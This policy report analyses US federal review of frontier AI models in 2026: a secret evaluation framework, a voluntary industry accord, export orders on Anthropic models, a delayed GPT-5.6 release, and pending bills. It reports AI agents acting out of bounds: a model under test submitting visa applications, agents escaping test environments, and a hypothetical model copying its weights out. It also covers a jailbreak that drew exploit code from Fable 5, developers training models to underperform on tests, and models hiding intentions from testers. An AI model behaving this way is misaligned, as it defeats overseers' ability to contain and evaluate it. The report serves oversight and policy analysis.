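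The next day, officials went through the framework in private with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also lists Microsoft and reports that the White House had no plans to publish the details, which only a select group of companies that might take part would know.

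Three of these companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested changes to a draft of it in late July, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. A White House official told Politico that the administration was talking to many more companies. Consulting developers makes sense because the scheme depends on their consent, but outsiders can't see which of their changes were accepted.

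The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the government does not seem to have published it by 4 December. The government has not announced any revision, but this is weak evidence that the text has stayed the same, because officials and companies could amend a secret document without anyone else noticing.

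The order's text is therefore the best public guide to the review. Outsiders don't know what the threshold is, whether the NSA has found that any model is covered, or what officials do when a model does poorly on a test. They also can't check whether the framework meets De Mooy's demands for defined outcomes and release by default.

Five Democratic senators complained about this in a letter that Kirsten Gillibrand wrote, calling the administration's handling of frontier AI an "unpredictable approach" and asking for details, Fortune reports. In October the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to accept AI outputs on faith in institutions when evidence could be verified. The public has to rely on that same faith when a review is secret and produces no public findings.

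There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn tests that circulate widely. A model that has seen the questions during training can score well without having the skill being tested. If a high score brings restrictions, a developer could also use the questions to train the model to do badly. A good cyber test might also contain unpatched software flaws, which attackers could exploit if the test were published.

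These reasons justify keeping the questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long each step takes and whether a company can contest a result without revealing any questions. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, but not the framework, so the White House could probably publish most of the framework without changing the order. Not publishing it weakens the review, because a developer outside the group can't prepare for it and Congress has trouble judging whether a voluntary scheme is enough.

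### The Accord of 29 September

After the summer's hacking incidents the White House turned to the companies themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

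- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has faults corrected;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same question;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company solves the problems.

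The companies will also meet to agree on standards. The Accord leaves open whether these steps should later become laws or regulations.

The accord covers more than the June order, which deals only with cyber skills and does not address how a company supervises its own training. But it gives the government no role in the checking. There is no government-appointed auditor and no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

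Legally, the Accord did not replace the order, which is still in force. A company can sign the Accord and also bring its models to the NSA. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a shift from government scrutiny in June to corporate "self-policing" in September, which fits the politics fairly well.

### Clayton's task force and the December deadlines

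On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, an undersecretary in the Department of War.

The task force first acted after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and to correct it at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

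It is less clear what they could do to a company that stayed silent. Baker Botts reports that the group is still considering whether and how existing liability laws could hold AI companies to account. Ferguson has more power at the FTC, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and will probably demand documents and testimony. Such an investigation examines past conduct and does not subject models to testing before release.

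The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". According to Stan, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord.

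On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories, which now included SpaceX in place of xAI, and set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a process for putting internal technical controls in place |
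| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that Semafor still described the agreement as nonbinding, though it thought the meeting added weight.

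The auditors arrive a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The statement also sets no completion date for the technical controls, which should keep a model from entering other people's systems. The companies only have to produce a plan for these controls by the end of December, described as a "roadmap and timeline" in the fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

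### Why an auditor is not a government reviewer

An auditor under the Accord examines whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, while a government tester under the June order examines what the model can do. A company can do well in the audit and badly in the government test.

Suppose the invented company's rule allows it to release any model that solves fewer than 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 25%. An auditor confirms that the staff ran the tests properly, that the monitoring software was on and that the board received the results, so the company passes. The NSA, with harder questions and knowledge of real attacks, might consider the same model dangerous enough to cover. The auditor would still have done the audit correctly, because the company chose the limit and the Accord does not give the auditor a better one.

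Unlike a government tester, the auditor is also hired by the company, and its reports go to a committee of the company's board. The Accord as quoted contains no promise to publish the reports or send them to the government. Each company may also choose a different method, so six good audits might not show which of six models is most capable at hacking. A single government tester can give all six the same tests. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests itself and publishes the results.

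Auditors have some advantages over government officials. An auditor inside a company can find out that engineers switched off a monitor during a test, which an official who only sends questions to the finished model would miss. Auditors can also stay for months, while officials have at most 30 days under the order. With $10 million a year, CAISI could not inspect the daily work of six large laboratories. The sensible arrangement would use both auditors and officials, and would let officials read the audit reports. At present, a company's promise to hire an auditor does not show that the government has reviewed its models.

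### Does any federal measure reach a training run?

On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate models, the closest thing to federal rules on training. The practices cover incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and thereby breaches the limits on its task or escapes human oversight. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes them.

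The agencies advise companies to give agents only the access they need, and to let them connect to the network only through a monitored gateway and only to a short list of permitted addresses. Companies should watch especially for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. They can also place harmless decoys, called canaries, outside the permitted area to raise an alarm if an agent escapes and touches one. After an incident, companies should shut down the agents, preserve the weights and records for the investigation, and check that the safeguards work before restarting.

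The federal guidance recommends that a company start or resume a training run only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Under a mandatory system, a licensing authority would make this decision. The guidance leaves it to the company's management, which has a financial interest in going ahead because it has paid for the chips.

According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies' guidance draws partly on CAISI's experience in testing frontier models securely. The advice is sensible, and companies have their own reasons to follow it after a summer in which agents broke out of test environments. The agencies ask companies to voluntarily share information on incidents and near misses, but not on uneventful runs, and remind them of any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

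| Measure | Connection with training | What the developer has to tell the government about a run |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | testers may receive unreleased models | no known duty |
| Executive Order 14409 | a developer may ask about a model still under development | nothing |
| Accord | companies promise to monitor models during training | nothing |
| October practices | advice on containing agents during training and tests | nothing; reports of incidents are voluntary |
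| Task force's instruction | could cover rogue behaviour during training | incidents only, with unclear legal force |

The public record shows no federal measure in force that requires a developer to announce a large training run, report its size or let an official inspect it, and none that restores the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order. Companies that choose to join the secret framework might be asked for such information. Officials can also ask any developer how large its next run will be, but the developer is free not to answer. The FTC might obtain records of past runs if they were relevant to its investigation, though probably long after the training had ended.

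## How voluntary has US review been in practice?

The White House calls its review of frontier models voluntary. In June 2026, before officials had finished the review framework, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two models the company had just released. Two weeks later, White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back a model it was about to release.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July

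Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5, the version for the general public, runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company test Fable 5's safeguards by trying to break them in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total.

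Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) links the order that followed to White House concern about Chinese access to Mythos 5.

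At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country.

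Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Access to the models returned in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. De Mooy reports that the government approved roughly 100 organisations and has published no criteria for choosing them. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Sources disagree about the length of the episode because Hogue-Spears counts the 18 days the controls were in force, while De Mooy counts the 19 days until customers had Fable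 5 again.

Under the terms Lutnick attached, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued older cooperation, but Anthropic made promises about future models while it needed the government to lift a licence requirement. Under Executive Order 14409, the government could only have invited it to make them.

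### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from other models on the market.

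Anthropic's remedy was to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. This remedy raises the same doubt, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The company writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but outsiders can't check this against a government report because the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. There is also a reasonable case for the officials. Only the safeguards kept hundreds of millions of users from the full abilities of a model that Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than nearly any human expert. An official who learned of one flaw in them might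 not want to wait for proof of a more serious one. But Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, so Anthropic had to guess what it should fix.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack they make possible;
- how easily someone can turn them into a real attack;
- how easily others can find them.

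By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and could benefit from it, but with an agreed scale of this kind, the two sides could have argued about the technique's scores before the shutdown.

### GPT-5.6, 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to government officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

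According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman discussed the model on Wednesday, 24 June, with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI had reason to want the same assurance, since the Commerce Department had restricted Fable three days after its launch even though federal officials had helped test its safeguards beforehand.

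News came out the next day that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

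OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 companies on Friday, 26 June, the same day Lutnick let trusted partners resume using Mythos 5. Accounts differ on how much say officials had over which companies were included. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved it. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI told them it sent names and the government gave feedback. If that feedback could remove a name, officials had a veto, and a company left off the list would not know whether OpenAI or the government had rejected it.

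OpenAI did not think the model reached the "critical" level in its safety policy. In tests on the browser Firefox and on Chromium, the software behind Chrome, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, so some delay might have happened without the request. The company still objected to the procedure and did not want it to become the "long-term default".

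During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the date that night. The launch took place on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed it while officials reviewed security risks.

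This roughly followed the procedure in Executive Order 14409, with about a month of government previews, then release to trusted partners, then to the public. But nobody had written the rules yet. De Mooy points out that nothing defined when the review started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen if time ran out. OpenAI got the wide release it had hoped for within a couple of weeks, but the government had no deadline to meet.

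### What officials asked and what they called it

The White House disputed the report of a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that developers alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the executive order's ban on mandatory licensing and described the tests and meetings as voluntary.

Legally, the US review of GPT-5.6 was voluntary. No statute or order required OpenAI to delay the release, and the company described its participation as voluntary. It could have released the model to everyone on 26 June without breaking any publicly known rule.

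Other officials had spoken of approval. Lutnick wanted GPT-5.6 tested and approved. On 30 June he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports. Fable 5 did need permission at the time, because Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement on it. So when OpenAI received its request, the government had just shown that it could take a competitor's best models off the market in one evening, which the White House statement does not mention.

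### Later releases and who delayed them

Both cases predate the secret framework of August. Since then the companies themselves have announced most of the known delays.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after concluding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level for cyber skills, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September it opened Astra to a limited set of organisations, with subscribers to follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first users were businesses, which were to use the time before wider access to fix weaknesses. There seems to be no public record of a request to delay Astra, or of whether federal testers had access to it and for how long. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

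Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a mixed case. When Google announced the model on 30 September, it gave access first to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it was taking part in a voluntary government process for access before release, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google presented the phased release as its own choice, but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that the company also made wide release depend on finishing tests with US agencies and trusted partners. With no public release date, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies delayed the release. Officials could in principle postpone such a release by testing for longer, without asking Google to wait.

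Anthropic announced the largest delay so far on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

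| Model | Federal access before wide release | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | yes, in the weeks before launch | withdrawn three days after launch | Commerce Department, by an order that led Anthropic to withdraw it |
| GPT-5.6 | previews for about a month, then CAISI tests | 13 days with selected partners only | White House offices, by request |
| GPT-6 Astra | not publicly known | slower release, with more safety tests | OpenAI |
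| Gemini 4 Argon | yes, for an unannounced period | selected users first, no date for the rest | Google, with federal tests as a condition |
| Anthropic's next model | training has not begun | start of training moved by at least six weeks | Anthropic |

A company's stated reason for a decision is weaker evidence of its cause than a government order. OpenAI and Google may have been cautious partly because of what happened in June, and a developer that expects a government request can avoid it by limiting the release first. The table shows who announced each decision, not necessarily who caused it.

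The administration also informally asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release. The institute is one of the best-equipped government testers, and the administration had said it wanted such testing done. It reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

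### Why a company agrees to a request

De Mooy suggests that developers probably judge that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The two summer cases allow a rough comparison.

Suppose the invented company is about to launch its model and officials ask it to wait 13 days, as OpenAI did. If it refuses, it risks an order that takes the model offline for 19 days. If only lost days matter, the company should comply only if it thinks the chance of an order is above 13/19, or 68%. But losing a product that customers already depend on is worse than launching late. If each day of shutdown hurts the company three times as much as a day of delay, it should comply once the chance of an order exceeds 13/57, or about 23%. After what happened to Anthropic, the company could put the chance that high even if officials made no threat.

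Several things made it hard for developers to refuse review in the summer of 2026. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, so Anthropic had to comply before it could object. Developers cannot easily separate users by nationality, so an order restricting foreigners' access can cut off domestic users too. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier, and a company preparing to go public has good reason to settle a dispute with its government quickly. Customers also learned that they could lose a supplier overnight, which makes a model with official approval easier to sell.

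The US government is also a customer, and it can stop using a product without relying on export law. Semafor reports that on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed a ban on Mythos. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act as another possible way to force companies to hand over their models.

Developers also have some leverage. The government needs their staff to explain the models, and it wants the models for its own cyber defence. It also worries about falling behind China, so holding back American models for months would undermine its own policy. This may explain why both episodes ended within three weeks.

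### What a company could challenge in court

OpenAI would have had little to challenge in court, because it had agreed to a request. A company that refuses a request without penalty has no need to sue. A practical legal challenge therefore starts with a binding order, such as the letter to Anthropic.

Lawyers call the Commerce Department's letter an "is informed" letter because the department uses it to inform one company that a particular export needs a licence, without having to write a general rule first. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable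 risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown sees several weak points in the letter. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. It is unclear that a model fits this definition, and Lutnick did not name the other item. An earlier rule, which the administration has chosen not to enforce, covered a model's weights, whereas the letter concerned the model itself.

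The argument about remote access is probably stronger. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over such access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. China's draft export rules also exempt access through an API, so on this point Lutnick's letter went further than the Chinese proposal.

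A third problem is that the letter covered every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer at an American firm, while the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

The government would have arguments too. Reddie notes that export law gives the Commerce Department considerable flexibility over technologies with both civilian and military uses, and that the department has repeatedly treated advanced AI as falling within its authority. Judges are often cautious in national security cases. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions made under it from the normal rules for court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers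 or violated the Constitution.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued anyway. The company, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the letter, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. A short-lived order is hard to challenge because the company subject to it loses its market on the first day, and the government can withdraw the order before a judge rules, leaving the legal question unresolved for the next order.

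### Licensing or cooperation?

Critics of the administration think the United States already licenses its most capable models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says an "informal" licensing regime has existed since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. The National (2026) considered the June measures far more heavy-handed than anything President Biden had proposed.

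The administration's defenders can answer that it issued only one binding order, covering two versions of one model, and lifted it within three weeks. Anthropic had worked with officials for ten weeks by the end of June, and OpenAI previewed its model before anyone asked it to limit the launch. Axios's source denied that the administration was suddenly becoming stricter and attributed the intervention to the strength of the model. Hogue-Spears is more accurate than either side when he writes that requests "move release calendars without a mandate" and that the government uses its export authority when cooperation isn't enough.

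The critics were largely right about the strongest American models between 12 June and 9 July. The government decided or influenced who could use the best products of two companies, and both companies waited for its signal before a wide release. The government had published no criteria and set no deadline. This arrangement worked much like a licence for the public versions of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

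The evidence since then supports a weaker claim. No second order like the one against Anthropic has become public, and the companies themselves gave reasons for the known delays. The government and the companies still negotiate delays, backed by a government power that no court is known to have confirmed or rejected. Bove calls the settlement with Anthropic a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and the description still fits because Lutnick could send another letter at any time.

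No company is publicly known to have refused a government request and released a Mythos-class model on its own schedule. Doing so openly would be the best test of US review, because if the developer faced no consequences, the review would be voluntary in practice as well as in law.

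## What would mandatory federal review require?

Only Congress can turn the present review into a lasting legal duty. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to do this, the American AI Security Act, in the House on 10 November 2026. The bill would bar developers from releasing a powerful new model until the NSA had examined it or the deadline for examining it had passed.

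Gottheimer had announced the bill on 18 September, and some reports, such as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, give that as the day he introduced it.

### What a developer would owe the NSA

The Commerce Department would work with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models", according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Before first releasing a model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

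The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is broader than the June executive order, which concerns only cyber capabilities, but it still leaves out loss of control. A model that hid its intentions from its testers could pass if it had no unusual ability to help with hacking or weapons.

New Jersey 101.5 describes the NSA's access as "full". If full access includes a version of the model without safeguards, testers could measure what the model can do after someone removes them, which matters most for open-weight models. If it includes a copy of the weights, the NSA would have to protect that copy from foreign spies.

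Neither account explains which models would be covered. If the Commerce Department chose the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the invented company's model, at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would need a review, but it would not if the threshold were 10^26. If the department instead chose a test of hacking skill, officials would have to examine the model before they knew whether they had to review it.

The NSA would end its review with recommendations, and MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry them out before deploying the model. The agency could therefore block a model by recommending something the developer cannot do, such as removing the model's ability to find software flaws without making it worse at programming. To prevent this, the final law would need to limit what the agency may recommend or let developers appeal.

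The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of another 30. If the government did not complete the review in time, the developer could deploy the model. The bill would therefore require approval with a deadline, and give developers the release by default that De Mooy wants.

### A calendar for one model

Suppose the bill has become law and covers the invented company's model. The company plans to launch on 1 April, so it gives the NSA access and all the documents on 1 March. The review period starts the next day, and the NSA uses all of it.

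| What happens | Without extension | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's time runs out | 31 March | 30 April |
| Release if the NSA recommends nothing | 1 April | 1 May |
| Release if it recommends changes that take ten days | 11 April | 11 May |
| Release if it has not finished | 1 April | 1 May |

The review doesn't delay the launch if the NSA finds nothing and needs only its first 30 days, because the company had planned for them. If the NSA extends the review and the company then needs ten days to make changes, the launch is 40 days late.

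The deadline limits the NSA's review, but not the time the company needs to carry out the recommendations. If the NSA asked for further training that took two months, the launch would move to the end of May even without an extension. Officials who were short of time could issue broad recommendations on day 30, since the company would be free to launch if the review were unfinished. They could also delay the start of the review period by calling the documents incomplete, unless the regulations define a complete file.

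Reviews of a model's later versions could together take longer than the review of the first. A company that makes a substantial modification every three months would spend 120 days a year under review, or 240 if the NSA always took its extension. If monthly updates counted as substantial, the company would be under review almost continuously. If almost nothing counted, a company could submit a modest model and then add dangerous skills in an update without another review. The regulations would also have to specify whether changes the NSA recommended could trigger a new review.

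The review timeline would begin when the company has a model it wants to release. The bill as reported would not require the company to tell anyone about a training run in progress or about its internal use of the model. The NSA would learn about the training from documents, after the training had finished.

### Rival proposals and their reach into training

Obernolte and Trahan's Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 relies on disclosure rather than approval. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a discussion draft in June, two days after Trump signed the executive order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* sets out the main duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers:

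- how it assesses catastrophic risks, and where it draws the line;
- how it protects the weights;
- how it decides on internal use as well as public release.

Developers would also publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release, describing the model's risks and the steps taken to address them. Since the report could appear the same day as the model, officials could not rely on it to prevent a release.

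The draft became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan have introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill goes further than the draft in two ways. Licensed outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

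This emergency power covers training runs. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* counts dangers from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, including a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. If the hypothetical company's half-trained model began copying its own weights to outside servers, the Secretary could stop the run, provided someone told him and he judged the danger imminent. Without an emergency, the company would not need permission to train or release a model.

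In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. The bill would ban anyone from deploying a system without doing so, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the ban would not cover models that did badly in the tests. Officials could ask how a developer had trained its system, but the bill does not require their approval before a training run.

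*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework published in October by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group. The framework, which is a proposal for policymakers and not a bill, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would address a weakness of any review that starts at release, because a company whose AI does much of its research could improve its models several times before it has a product to submit. Congress may soon consider a similar requirement. Trahan is adding disclosure and audits of such self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

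Two more bills would let the government stop AI systems without reviewing each model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue threshold exempts any commercial model in its first months on the market. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. But the July breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

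The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would restrict training more than the other proposals. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Must a release wait for the government? | Does it reach training? |
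|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | in two House committees | yes, for the NSA's review | only through documents |
| Great American AI Act | draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | no | published rules on weights and internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | introduced, under revision | only after an emergency order | yes, in an emergency |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | introduced, not law | the developer must join the testing programme | information on request |
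| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | proposal, not a bill | no such rule reported | disclosure of AI's part in development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | in a House committee | no | no |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | introduced in both houses | yes, by a ban on superintelligence | yes, by a pause |

The idea of mandatory federal review predates all of these. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned deploying risky models. The sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before the congressional term ended, and it lapsed.

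A duty to wait also needs a penalty larger than what a developer would gain by launching early. MeriTalk and New Jersey 101.5 mention no penalty in their coverage of the American AI Security Act. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so a developer who paid the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day might still gain by launching early. The AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day would exceed that income, and its maximum for defying an emergency order is ten times as high.

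### Objections and replies

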